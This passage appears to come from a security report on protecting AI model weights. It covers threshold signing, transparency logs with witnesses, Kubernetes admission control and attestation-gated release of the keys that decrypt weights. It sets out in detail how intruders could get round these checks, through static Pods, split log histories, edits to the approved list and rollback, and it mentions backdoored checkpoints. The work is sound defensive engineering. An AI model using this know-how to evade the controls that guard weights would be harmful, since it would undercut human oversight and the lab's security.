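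If the holders of the key shares sign whatever they are shown, threshold signing protects against key theft but not against an attacker who controls the builder. It also doesn't stop an attacker with signing access if one request from the release system makes every holder sign. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message so that they "do not operate as signing oracles for arbitrary messages", but FROST can't provide this check because which messages are acceptable depends on the application.

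### Signers that check for themselves

The remedy is for each signer to independently determine what it should sign before it releases its share. For the inference server, each signing machine could be one of the rebuilders in the $k$-of-$n$ rule. It would ignore any digest the coordinator sends, check the release against its own copy of the policy, and sign only the digest its own build produces.

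If one signer's build has the digest `9f3a` and another's has `e7b2`, they compute different values of the challenge $c$ in FROST, and their partial signatures don't add up to a valid signature on either image. So the cluster needs to check only one signature to know that $t$ signers signed the same digest.

Rebuilding is expensive, and a lab may want some signers to do something cheaper, such as checking the release builder's provenance attestation. But an implant on that builder would fool all of these signers at once. Suppose $r$ of the $n$ signers rebuild, and an attacker controls the release builder and $m$ of the signers. The attacker can count on the $m$ signers they control and the $n - r$ that don't rebuild, so the lab is safe only if

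$$m + (n - r) < t$$

Under a 3-of-5 rule, three rebuilding signers are enough if the attacker controls none of the five. Four must rebuild to withstand one compromised signer, and all five must rebuild to withstand two.

Two of the remedies that Rivas and colleagues suggest for Bybit also apply here. One is an internal service that checks each transaction against preset rules, much as each signing machine would check a release against its policy. The other is a simpler wallet. Bybit mostly needed to make transfers, but its wallet could also run arbitrary code, and the attackers exploited this. A signing key for a lab's inference servers should likewise sign only one kind of statement, with a few fields that a program can fully check, because a key that can sign any file is much harder to protect.

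### Routine and emergency releases

A lab that ships dozens of images a day can't expect people to examine each one. They would soon approve requests by habit, which Rivas and colleagues consider highly likely whenever people have to sign data they can't read. Machines are better suited to approving routine releases, because a program can compare two digests repeatedly without becoming less accurate.

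Machines that sign automatically have to be online, where intruders can reach them. TUF forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for files they may install. It allows automated signing only for minor jobs, such as re-signing a timestamp so that an attacker can't pass off an old list as current. A lab that automates its daily releases breaks this rule. It can limit the danger by putting the automated signers under different administrators and on separate networks, and by keeping offline keys for rare decisions such as adding a signer, changing the rules or replacing the automated keys.

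*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter human control over the most sensitive operations. The draft standard describes defences that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state attackers. Under its dual-authorization control, two authorised people must approve privileged commands, especially those involving the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian from the highest of five staff vetting levels. The lab can enforce the rule with split cryptographic keys or a multi-person approval system.

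An ordinary 2-of-$n$ scheme doesn't satisfy the custodian requirement, because two non-custodians could sign together. The lab could instead require two signatures, one from a key that only custodians hold.

The control also specifies who approves a command, but not what they must check first. Elsewhere, Thiergart and colleagues require all code to complete testing and signing before it enters a Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network where programs may access the most sensitive weights. But if the two approvers see only a digest and a note that the tests passed, they depend on the test system just as Bybit's signers depended on a web page.

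#### When there is no time

A lab will eventually need to replace a vulnerable inference server at three in the morning when two of its five signers are unreachable. If it kept an emergency key for such cases that one person could use alone, attackers would target that key. LiteLLM's relaxed approval rule in October 2026 is a warning against making exceptions for speed.

One on-call engineer could be allowed to shut down a server or block an image, since a thief with that power could at worst cause an outage. Starting new code next to the weights should always require the full threshold. A 3-of-5 rule still works when two signers are missing, and automated signers can sign at any hour.

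Returning to last week's image also requires the signers to issue new metadata, with a higher version number, that lists the old image. TUF clients reject metadata with a lower version number than they have already seen, because otherwise an attacker could bring back an old version with a known flaw. Labs should rehearse returning to an old image before they need to do it.

### Lost shares and hardware modules

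Under a 3-of-5 rule, the lab can lose two shares and still sign. It should replace lost shares promptly, which it can do without rebuilding the key. In the small example, if holder 2 loses the share 11, the other two can recover it from the line through their points, because the value at 2 is halfway between 8 and 14. In a real protocol, the holders add random numbers that cancel in the total, so that nobody learns anyone else's share.

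If more than two of the five shares are lost, the key can't be recovered, and the lab needs a higher authority that its clusters already trust, such as TUF's root role, to approve a new one. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide from the device-software company Foundries.io, describes a system that requires two signatures to approve production software. Whoever has the root key can replace a lost targets key, which is used to sign releases. The guide recommends storing the root and targets keys in separate files so that more administrators can sign releases without seeing the root key.

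No higher role can replace the root keys, so a lab that loses too many of them has to update its machines some other way. It is worse if attackers compromise a threshold of root keys. TUF's specification warns that it is then safest to assume they have already installed malware, and that recovering safely is "nearly impossible".

Backing up key shares makes them less likely to be lost but more likely to be stolen. Five backup shares in the same safe amount to a complete key, so each backup needs a separate location and a different person responsible for it. If a share goes missing, someone else may have it, so the lab should refresh all the other shares unless it is sure the missing one was destroyed.

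Hardware security modules suit separate signatures because each signer can use an ordinary module with an ordinary key. FROST needs a device that can compute partial signatures and manage nonces, which many modules can't do. A lab may therefore have to run that code on a locked-down server or a programmable module. Using modules from different makers reduces the chance of a shared flaw. Trail of Bits recommends dedicated hardware and separate networks for signing, so that a breach of the company's everyday systems doesn't reach the signers directly. But a module protects only the key. It doesn't stop a signer from being tricked into approving a malicious transaction, as Bybit's signers were, even though they used hardware devices.

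### NIST's threshold project and post-quantum schemes

The US still has no official standard for threshold signatures. The FROST specification is an informational document, not an internet standard. NIST has published reports on threshold schemes since 2019, and in January 2026 it asked researchers to submit designs. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires that, for the kinds of signatures NIST already specifies, an ordinary verifier accept the threshold version. Designers must also prove their scheme secure against holders who actively cheat, argue that it withstands an attacker who chooses which holders to corrupt as the protocol runs, and discuss how holders could recover after a compromise.

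NIST has since held three rounds of previews, which drew 26, 10 and 24 written proposals. They include FROST and several threshold versions of ECDSA, another widely used signature scheme. As of November 2026, NIST had not confirmed deadlines for the full submissions, which must include open-source code and test results. Even after receiving them, NIST aims only to collect and analyse reference material, which may later lead to recommendations. A lab that needs threshold signing in 2027 shouldn't wait for this process.

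FROST would also be insecure against a large enough quantum computer, which could work back from $sG$ to $s$. NIST has standardised signatures designed to resist quantum computers, mainly ML-DSA, but their keys are harder to split between holders. An ML-DSA signer has to keep certain secret numbers small, and discard and retry any signature that would leak information about the key. The weights in Shamir's method turn small numbers into large ones, and the holders have to agree on each retry without revealing why.

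Several of the proposals to NIST address this problem. Mithril, Quorus and TALUS are threshold versions of ML-DSA. PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* gives Mithril's full title as "Efficient Threshold ML-DSA from Secret Sharing with Short Shares", where "short shares" refers to the need for small numbers. ATMACA is a threshold version of FALCON, another quantum-resistant signature, and Haystack is a threshold scheme for signatures built only from hash functions. TORTL generates keys jointly for both elliptic-curve schemes and lattice schemes, the family that includes ML-DSA. The Mithril, TALUS and TORTL teams report that patents or pending patents may apply, which could slow adoption.

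A lab doesn't need any of these to get a quantum-resistant threshold today. It can give each of five signers an ordinary ML-DSA key and have the cluster require three valid signatures. The signatures are larger, at a few kilobytes each, but still negligible beside a container image. The lab could also mix algorithms, for example by requiring both an ML-DSA and an Ed25519 signature from each signer, so that breaking one algorithm isn't enough for a forgery.

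Newly discovered weaknesses, like quantum computers, are a reason to plan for a change of algorithm. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed weaknesses in cryptography that they had found and reported to the US government, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. A lab should be able to replace a signing algorithm across all its clusters within days. With TUF, the root role can do this by signing a new list of keys, if the verifiers already support the new algorithm and the root keys don't all depend on the broken one.

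## Transparency logs for signed software

Threshold signing makes a forgery less likely, but if an attacker obtains enough key shares, the lab may not find out for a long time. A transparency log makes a forgery harder to hide. It is an append-only record of what the lab has signed or released, and the lab's clusters accept only artifacts that are in it. Someone with a stolen key can still use their own laptop to sign a malicious inference server, but to run it on the clusters they have to add an entry that the lab can see.

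A log doesn't stop anyone from adding a bad entry. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that an attacker can sign malicious metadata with a compromised identity and log it like any other. Most of the benefit comes from monitors, which are programs or people that read every new entry and look for ones they didn't expect.

### Merkle trees

A transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, so anyone can detect a deletion or an edit by checking a few hashes. If the same list were kept in an ordinary database, its administrator could quietly delete a row.

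Suppose a log has four entries, $e_1$ to $e_4$, each with the name, version and digest of a released image. The log server hashes each entry to get $L_1$ to $L_4$, then hashes the results in pairs:

$$N_{12} = H(L_1, L_2), \qquad N_{34} = H(L_3, L_4), \qquad R_4 = H(N_{12}, N_{34})$$

(Real logs put one prefix before entries and another before pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.) $R_4$ is the root, and changing any entry changes it. The log server signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a tree head.

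#### Inclusion proofs

A cluster that receives the image described in $e_3$ needs to know that $e_3$ is in the log. The inclusion proof consists of two hashes, $L_4$ and $N_{12}$. The cluster hashes $e_3$ itself to get $L_3$, then checks that

$$H(N_{12}, H(L_3, L_4)) = R_4$$

To fake this, an attacker would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. For a log of $2^{20}$ entries (about a million), the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a billion entries, it would contain 30 hashes. The lab can store the proof next to the image, as Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* recommends, so the cluster doesn't have to contact the log.

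#### Consistency proofs

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still has all the entries of an older one, in the same order. When the log had three entries, its root was $R_3 = H(N_{12}, L_3)$. To prove that the four-entry tree extends it, the log server sends $L_3$, $L_4$ and $N_{12}$. A verifier who kept $R_3$ checks two equations:

$$H(N_{12}, L_3) = R_3, \qquad H(N_{12}, H(L_3, L_4)) = R_4$$

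The same $N_{12}$ must satisfy both equations. If someone had replaced $e_1$ in between, the new tree would have a different $N_{12}$, and the first equation would fail.

### Split histories and witnesses

Neither proof shows that everyone received the same tree head. Suppose an intruder controls the log server and its signing key when the log has three entries. They create one version of the fourth entry for the lab's monitor, with the clean image `9f3a`, and another for the cluster, with the malicious image `e7b2`. Both resulting tree heads have valid signatures and are consistent with $R_3$. The cluster starts `e7b2`, and the monitor never sees that entry.

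To prevent this, independent witnesses can countersign the tree head. Each witness stores the last tree head it signed for a log. When the log grows, the server sends the witness a new tree head and a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof is correct. An honest witness that has signed the head with `9f3a` will therefore refuse to sign the one with `e7b2`. The *tlog cosignature* specification recommends that clients check for a quorum of these signatures before trusting an inclusion proof.

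How large the quorum has to be depends on what the monitor does. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses, the intruder controls $m$ of them, and everyone requires $q$ signatures. Honest witnesses sign one history and corrupt ones sign both, so the two histories can collect at most $n + m$ signatures between them. The intruder needs $2q$, so the lab is safe if

$$2q > n + m$$

With three witnesses, one of them corrupt, all three would have to sign. If the monitor also fetches the latest tree head from every witness, the lab only needs $q > m$, meaning more signatures than there are corrupt witnesses. At least one honest witness will then have signed the cluster's version of the log, and the monitor will find it there. A 2-of-3 rule is enough in this case, as long as the monitor raises an alarm when a witness doesn't respond.

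The alternative to witnesses is gossip, in which the log's users compare tree heads with each other. A-SIT, an Austrian information security centre, notes that gossip needs broad participation. A lab could arrange that easily because it owns all the machines, but an intruder on its network might be able to interfere with the comparison.

When a rule requires several logs, verifiers also have to count separate logs rather than entries. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a Sigstore library that counted entries, a flaw that let a single compromised log satisfy such a rule.

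### What public logs have caught and missed

#### Certificate Transparency

The idea of publicly logging signed software comes from website certificates. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. This led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. *RFC 9162*, its current specification, states the intent that browsers and other clients will eventually refuse certificates that aren't in a log. Many browsers now require evidence from at least two logs. That evidence is a signed promise to log the certificate, so a browser can accept the certificate before seeing proof that it was logged. A lab should require proof that software is in the log before accepting it.

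The logs have recorded bad certificates that their victims overlooked. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Fina called them internal tests. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025, even though it runs some of those logs and alerts its own customers to such certificates.

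Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes three failures in the company's certificate monitoring. The monitor didn't handle certificates for IP addresses. It also had too little filtering, so staff couldn't keep up with the alerts, and because of the noise Cloudflare hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains. Outsiders then sent two reports through its vulnerability programme, but staff misfiled both. A post to a public mailing list finally alerted the company.

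Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. But it was lucky that Fina logged them. Most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service don't require logging, so an attacker could have left the certificates out of the logs.

Certificate Transparency also remains vulnerable to split histories, according to Kong (2026), in *CTng*.

#### Go and Rekor

The Go programming language's checksum database is a transparency log of module digests. When a developer downloads a module for the first time, the Go tool compares its digest with the log. This makes it hard for an attacker to give one victim a doctored copy of a version that everyone else receives clean. This check doesn't help if the official release is malicious, but maintainers can use a service called GopherWatch to get an alert whenever a new version of their module appears.

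Rekor, Sigstore's log, records signatures. For attestations, it also records which repository and workflow made them. A companion program, rekor-monitor, alerts maintainers when someone uses their identity. Such an alert could have reached TanStack before the outside researcher did. It wouldn't have helped LiteLLM in March 2026, because those malicious packages had no signature to log.

Sigstore released a redesigned Rekor in October 2025 and promised to add witnesses soon. Sigstore's *Releases* page lists witnesses in the next version, released a month later.

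#### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduces a service that runs AI models on Apple's servers for iPhone, iPad and Mac users. Apple logs a measurement, or hash, of all the code on these servers. Users' devices send data only to servers that prove they run logged software.

Apple also publishes the software images for researchers to inspect, within 90 days of logging them or when the relevant updates come out, whichever is sooner. An image could handle users' requests for up to three months before any outsider looked at it. That delay is tolerable for holding Apple to its promises but much too long for stopping a theft.

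In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, as described in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple added an append-only ledger of the Google hardware it uses there, to reduce the risk of supply chain attacks.

### Meta's log of private files

Meta's Private Processing, which uses a language model to summarise WhatsApp messages on protected servers, is the published example closest to what a lab needs. Meta sends the digest of each release to Cloudflare, which logs and signs it, and WhatsApp will not connect to a server running unlogged software. Meta planned to publish the server images, but it shares private files, such as model weights, only with outside reviewers under confidentiality agreements.

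Security consultants from Trail of Bits audited the system before its launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, list several weaknesses in how it used the log:

| Weakness | What a malicious insider could have done | Recommended fix |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp didn't check which log a proof came from | Logged a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored | Write the expected log's name into the app |
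| Proofs never expired | Brought back an old image with a known flaw | Set a minimum version, and perhaps make proofs expire after 24 hours |
| The digest of a set of private files left out their names | Included a harmless-looking extra file, then renamed it so that the server loaded it as weights | Hash the whole package, including names |
| A failed check on private files didn't stop the server | Loaded files that weren't in the log | Refuse to start |
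| Nothing linked one state of the log to the next | Rewritten the log's history, with Cloudflare's help | Chain the states together, or use a Merkle tree |

Meta fixed the first four. It left the last one for later, replying that an attack would already need two separate organisations to cooperate.

The failed check is probably the easiest mistake for a lab to repeat. When the auditors altered a logged file, the checking program printed an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that many of the problems would have shown up in negative testing (deliberately giving a system bad input). A lab could try to start an unlogged image on every cluster each day and raise an alarm if it runs.

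### Logging secret builds

A lab can't publish its images, and even the names in a log entry could reveal an unannounced project. The lab also has to check its tools' default settings. Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!* notes that Cosign, a popular signing tool, uploads signatures to the public Rekor log unless the user turns this off.

One option is to use a public log but blind the entries. For each release, the lab picks a long random number $r$ and logs only

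$$e = H(r, \text{name}, \text{version}, \text{digest})$$

The cluster receives $r$ with the image, recomputes $e$ and checks the inclusion proof. Outsiders see only a meaningless number. The random value $r$ matters because people can test guesses against a plain hash of something short or predictable. Meta's logs, for example, include hashes of the prompts given to its language model, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). If a prompt were hashed on its own, anyone who guessed its exact wording could confirm the guess.

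The lab's monitor needs $r$ for every genuine release. If it can't open an entry signed with the lab's key, it should raise an alarm, because an attacker who stole the key may have added the entry. Sigsum, a log design that accepts only signed checksums, would suit this approach.

The other option is to keep the whole log inside the lab and send outside witnesses only tree heads and consistency proofs, which contain nothing but hashes, signatures and the number of entries. Cloudflare does something similar for a separate WhatsApp log of users' encryption keys. It checks that each new state of the log correctly follows the last, but doesn't see names, phone numbers or the keys. This seems the better choice for most labs because less information leaves the lab.

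Either way, outsiders can see how often the lab releases software, and a burst of entries might reveal an upcoming launch. The lab can hide this by adding dummy entries at a steady rate.

#### Comparing the log with intended releases

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on whether the operator runs the log correctly from checks on whether the entries are legitimate, and warns that people often forget some of them. Witnesses do only the first job. They would happily countersign a log full of malware.

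The lab therefore has to match each log entry with an approved release, using a list that the release pipeline can't edit. This would expose an image signed with a stolen key or through signing access, unless the attacker could also add it to the list. It wouldn't expose an implant like SUNSPOT, because the altered image would have the expected name, version and timing. To catch that, the lab has to compare the logged digest with one from an independent rebuild.

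The monitor should also collect the digests of the images running on each cluster and look them up in the log. Otherwise it won't detect that a cluster's logging check has silently failed or that an attacker with control of the policy has switched it off. Logging each version of the admission policy would help too, since an attacker who changed a rule through the normal system and later restored it would leave two entries in the log.

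### Choosing the witnesses

A separate internal team is the easiest witness to set up. It can also be the monitor, because it is allowed to know what the log entries mean. But it shouldn't share a login system with the release team.

A cloud provider has different staff and administrators from the lab, and it can keep a witness running around the clock. But if it also hosts the lab's clusters and log, a breach of the provider could affect all three. Several large providers also build AI models, and a lab may not want a competitor to know how often it releases software.

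An outside auditor is the most independent option. Under a confidentiality agreement, it could also open some entries and check them against the lab's release records. It may have less experience running a service around the clock, and if clusters require its signature, its outages will delay releases.

A lab could use one of each with a 2-of-3 rule. Any one of them could then go offline without stopping deployment.

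### The delay before an alarm

A log entry helps prevent theft only if someone reacts in time. Suppose a malicious inference server can send out a model's one terabyte of weights at 10 gigabits per second. The copy takes about 13 minutes. If the monitor reads the log once an hour and an engineer takes another 20 minutes to respond, the server will probably finish sending the weights before anyone stops it.

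The lab can limit outgoing traffic to slow the theft, and have the monitor check the log every few seconds. It could also make the cluster wait by having the admission check reject any entry less than, for example, 30 minutes old. The check would use the witnesses' timestamps so that an attacker who controls the log can't backdate an entry. This resembles a minimum release age, except that the lab's own monitor does the checking.

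A fixed wait delays emergency releases and gives no protection if the monitor is broken. A stricter rule allows an image to start alongside the model weights only after the monitor has matched the image's log entry against a rebuild and signed the result. This usually takes seconds once the rebuild has finished, and a broken monitor then blocks releases instead of letting them through. The monitor is in effect another signer, so it needs the same protection as the others.

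Even a late alarm can help when an attacker alters a model instead of copying it. If the lab learns in March that it ran a malicious training image in January, the log contains the image's exact digest and the time it was logged. Engineers can search the cluster's job records for that digest, find the affected checkpoints and restore one saved before the image first ran.

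## Admission control and release of the keys that decrypt weights

Signatures, provenance attestations and log entries protect the weights only if some machine requires them. A lab can require them before the cluster starts a job and before a key service gives a running job the key that decrypts the weights.

### Checking a job before it starts

The best-documented check of the first kind is Google's Binary Authorization for Borg. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that Google built it to stop any one person from making an unapproved change to production code. The check applies equally to a dishonest employee and to an intruder using an employee's account.

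Every service on Borg has its own policy. By default, Google requires that:

- engineers can trace the image back to its source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months
- the code comes from a specified place in the company's repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed it
- the job's configuration has gone through the same review as the code.

The rule about configuration is easy to overlook. Suppose the genuine inference server, `9f3a`, has a setting for where it saves a copy of its memory after a crash. An attacker who could change that setting at launch and then crash the server might collect the weights from that copy without altering the image.

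Borg's controller checks the policy even when the person starting the job has permission to start it. A job that fails the check doesn't get the certificate it needs to use other services. The policy is tied to the identity that a job runs under, so the same image can be subject to stricter rules in production than in testing.

Google rechecks running jobs at least once a day because a policy may have changed since the jobs started, and it notifies the owners of any that no longer comply. In an emergency, a developer can override the check with a written justification. The system then saves a reference to the deployed code and alerts the central security team and the service's owners.

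Those arrangements make sense for a service that has to stay up, but they are too slow to protect weights. In the earlier example, a malicious server needed 13 minutes to send out a terabyte. A lab could keep the emergency override for starting jobs but configure the key service not to accept it. The emergency job would start, but it couldn't decrypt the weights.

The Kubernetes API server receives requests to change the cluster. The Kubernetes documentation describes admission controllers as code in this server that examines each request to create, change or delete an object, such as a job. A lab can connect an admission controller to a program that verifies an image's signature, provenance and log entry.

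A new policy will probably block some legitimate jobs at first. According to Google Cloud, Google first ran its policies in a mode that only reported violations, which let it find existing problems without disrupting production. A lab that does this should set a date for turning enforcement on, because reporting alone won't stop an attacker.

#### A third outcome

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that can accept an artifact, reject it, or quarantine it until someone examines it. Quarantine helps with artifacts from outside the lab that are awkward to accept or reject outright, such as a downloaded checkpoint with no provenance. The gate checks signed claims about how the artifact was made, including its data, code and training settings. It also checks claims about how to use the artifact safely, such as its file format and the network access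 it needs.

In one example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the file and records what is missing. The team could then convert the file to a safer format or obtain a signature. If the lab has a sandbox, the team could also load the file there, and the gate would block the file if it tried to contact an outside server.

The idea is sensible, but the four-page position paper has no results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate against three threats: a malicious package that replaces an internal one, malicious files from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and checkpoints with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score, so their planned count of false alarms on clean artifacts matters just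 as much. They acknowledge that static analysis can't reliably find a backdoor in the weights.

### Routes around the scheduler

An attacker can start a program on a Kubernetes machine without going through the API server. Each machine runs an agent called the kubelet, which usually starts containers on instructions from the API server. But the kubelet loads static Pods directly, which is the first risk listed in the Kubernetes documentation on bypass risks. An attacker who can write a file to the right directory can therefore start `e7b2`, the malicious inference server, and no admission controller can reject it.

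An administrator on the machine can also bypass admission control by starting an image directly through the container software or running a program outside any container. Someone who can write to etcd, the cluster's database, can bypass it by changing objects there without going through the API server.

Admission controllers also can't block reads. If the lab stores the weights' decryption key as a Kubernetes object, anyone with permission to read that object can fetch the key, however strict the admission policy is.

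The lab can close some of these gaps by having each machine verify an image just before running it, no matter where the instruction came from. But an intruder with administrator rights can turn off the check. Borg's certificates help more, since a program started another way doesn't receive one. An intruder who controls a machine where a genuine job is running could still try to copy the job's certificate from memory. So something outside the machine has to decide whether the machine may decrypt the weights, using evidence that its administrator can't forge.

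### Releasing the key to an attested machine

Remote attestation provides evidence of a machine's firmware, software and configuration. As the machine starts, its hardware records hashes of them, called measurements. It can then sign a report of these measurements with a key that never leaves the hardware.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how to use such reports to protect weights. The program that handles the weights runs in a trusted execution environment, where the hardware hides the program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

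The lab encrypts the weights with a data key $K$, then encrypts $K$ with a master key that stays in the key service. It can keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted $K$ in ordinary storage. For the inference server, a typical start would go like this:

1. The machine boots. Each stage hashes the next one before running it, and a security chip adds that hash to a running record, $r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}}, H(\text{next stage}))$. Software can add to the record but can't choose its value, so malware that loads later can't erase what came before.
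2. The trusted environment starts with `9f3a` inside it. The complete measurement, covering the boot stages and the server, is `4be0`.
3. The server creates a fresh key pair in protected memory and gets a random number from the key service.
4. The hardware signs a report containing `4be0`, the server's public key, the random number and whether debugging is on.
5. The key service verifies the hardware's signature and the random number, confirms that debugging is off, and looks for `4be0` on its list of approved measurements.
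6. The server sends the encrypted $K$. The key service decrypts it, encrypts it again with the server's public key, returns it and logs the release.
7. The server recovers $K$, decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators.

The signed report must contain the public key. Otherwise, an intruder on the host could send a genuine report with their own public key and receive $K$. The accelerators must also attest to their own state, since the weights end up in their memory.

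Here is what several attackers would get from the key service:

| What the attacker does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Signs `e7b2` with a stolen key and starts it through a static Pod | Its measurement isn't on the list, so it gets no key |
| Replays the report from a genuine server | The random number is wrong, so the service refuses |
| Starts `9f3a` with debugging on | The service refuses, because a debugger could read the weights |
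| Copies the encrypted weights from storage | They are unreadable without $K$, unless someone later breaks the encryption |
| Infects the release builder, whose images go on the approved list automatically | The malicious server gets the key |

An automatically updated list of approved measurements gives little more protection than a signature, because anyone who can get an image released can also get its measurement added to the list. A measurement should be added only after the log monitor has confirmed that a rebuild matches the image.

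Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference. If training happens outside a trusted environment, the finished weights exist unencrypted before they enter the system, and an unencrypted backup would defeat its protection entirely.

#### Approving a small loader

An inference server changes often, and every new version needs a new entry on the approved list. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a way to avoid this. Most of the server runs outside the trusted environment and never has access to unencrypted weights. A small loader inside it decrypts data, sends it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. The key service approves only the loader, which should rarely change.

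A small loader is also easier to audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend building the protected image from an empty base and adding only the libraries it needs, because a compromised library in the image could steal the weights.

But the programs that run on the accelerator still have to change. Anthropic's loader accepts any program its continuous integration server has signed. Someone with signing access there could run a malicious program next to the decrypted weights, and the loader's measurement would still be correct. That program might, for example, hide pieces of the weights in the results the loader sends back.

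Anthropic describes this as early research. It said it would rely on its computing providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, because the features needed to share encrypted memory with accelerators weren't yet well established.

### Who can change the approved list

If an attacker can add the measurement of `e7b2` to the approved list, the hardware will truthfully report that the malicious server is running, and the key service will send that server the key.

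Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which a lab keeps its encrypted weights and its key service in the same cloud account. An attacker takes over the administrator's login, finds the weights in storage, and edits the key service's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt them. The attacker needs only one edit and doesn't have to run anything in a trusted environment.

The lab could instead run its own key service on a separate machine. An attacker who controlled only the cloud account could then no longer edit the key-release policy. The paper claims that this setup "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor", but that is too strong, because whoever administers the machine can presumably edit the policy too. The lab would also have to protect the key and verify attestation reports itself. If its code checks the signatures on the reports incorrectly, an attacker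 can get a malicious server approved with a forged report.

A key service can also run inside a trusted environment, so that even its administrators can't read the master key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's recommendations for resisting state attackers as effectively requiring this. Some trusted environments have no permanent private storage, so the service may have to hold the key in memory and never shut down. In that case, the lab needs a plan for a power cut.

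#### Two key services

Anthropic is also exploring independent key services, run by outside parties who check the approved code for themselves. One way to use them is to split the data key into two random-looking parts:

$$K = K_1 \oplus K_2$$

The key $K$ that decrypts the weights is split into two parts so that $K = K_1 \oplus K_2$, where $\oplus$ means combining the two numbers bit by bit. Neither part alone reveals anything about $K$. The lab's service holds $K_1$ and an auditor's service holds $K_2$, each with its own approved list and administrators. An attacker who edits the lab's list gets only $K_1$.

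This is probably the strongest protection against policy control, as long as the auditor does more than copy the lab's list. But if either service goes down, no server can start. Sharing the key among three services so that any two can recover it, as in Shamir's method, would let servers start even with one service down.

#### Protecting each part of the policy

The approved list isn't the only thing an attacker might change:

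| What the attacker changes | What they gain | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Approved measurements | The key for a malicious server | Signatures from several people outside the build and cluster teams, and a log of every version |
| Trusted hardware makers' keys | The ability to forge attestation reports | Build these keys into the key service, so that changing them changes its own measurement |
| The key service's software | A service that skips its checks | Run it in a trusted environment, and require a threshold of signers to approve a replacement |
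| Admission rules | Permission to start malicious jobs | Store the rules where ordinary cluster administrators can't edit them |
| Emergency permissions | Access without the usual approval | A second person, a time limit and an immediate alert |

Admission rules in Kubernetes are usually objects in the cluster, so an administrator with enough permission can delete them. Kubernetes (2026) announced an alternative in version 1.36 that lets the API server read rules from files on its own disk. Nobody can remove these rules through the API, and they can block changes to the rules stored in the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, they apply from the moment the server starts, but the feature is still experimental and off by default.

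Loading admission rules from files on the API server's disk doesn't protect against someone who can edit those files. According to the design proposal, *KEP-5793*, the server watches the files for changes and reloads the rules while it is running. A lab should therefore give control of that disk to people who don't administer the cluster, and check the files' hashes from another machine.

#### Old versions and expiry

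Suppose version 40 of the approved list includes `1d0c`, an inference server later found to have a flaw that lets a specially written request run an attacker's code. The lab removes `1d0c` in version 41, but an attacker who restores version 40 from a backup can start the old server, exploit the flaw and read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The attack also works without any tampering if the lab forgets to remove the old entry.

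Like a TUF client, the key service should reject a list with a lower version number than the last one. It has to keep the latest number somewhere a restored backup can't reset, such as a hardware counter. Each approval should also expire, so that a forgotten server eventually loses access. A related feature in Microsoft's Azure cloud lets a customer attach both a release policy and an expiry date to a hardware-protected key. Expiry can cause outages, because a server that restarts after its approval lapses can't load the weights. The lab therefore needs an alarm well before an approval expires.

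Removing a measurement from the list doesn't take the key back from servers that already have it. If $K$ may have leaked, the lab has to re-encrypt the weights with a new key and delete the old copies. Re-encrypting a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, but it doesn't protect encrypted copies that the attacker has already taken.

#### Emergency access

Engineers sometimes need to repair a machine that holds weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. Instead, an engineer tells a coworker why they need access, and the coworker grants it for a limited time. This stops a thief who has stolen one login, but a thief who has also stolen a coworker's login can approve their own request.

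For an especially dangerous model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. That would suit a model that a few researchers use once a week, but a large public service restarts machines all day, so its key service would hardly ever be offline.

Apple removed emergency access from Private Cloud Compute. The servers have no remote login or debugging tools, so staff can't get in even during an outage. Each server can run only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. A security processor loads the list, and nothing can change it while the server is running.

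Apple also checks the hardware before it trusts a server's keys. It takes detailed images of the components during manufacturing. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams compare records. An outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys. Before sending a request, a user's device checks for both this certificate and a match in the public log.

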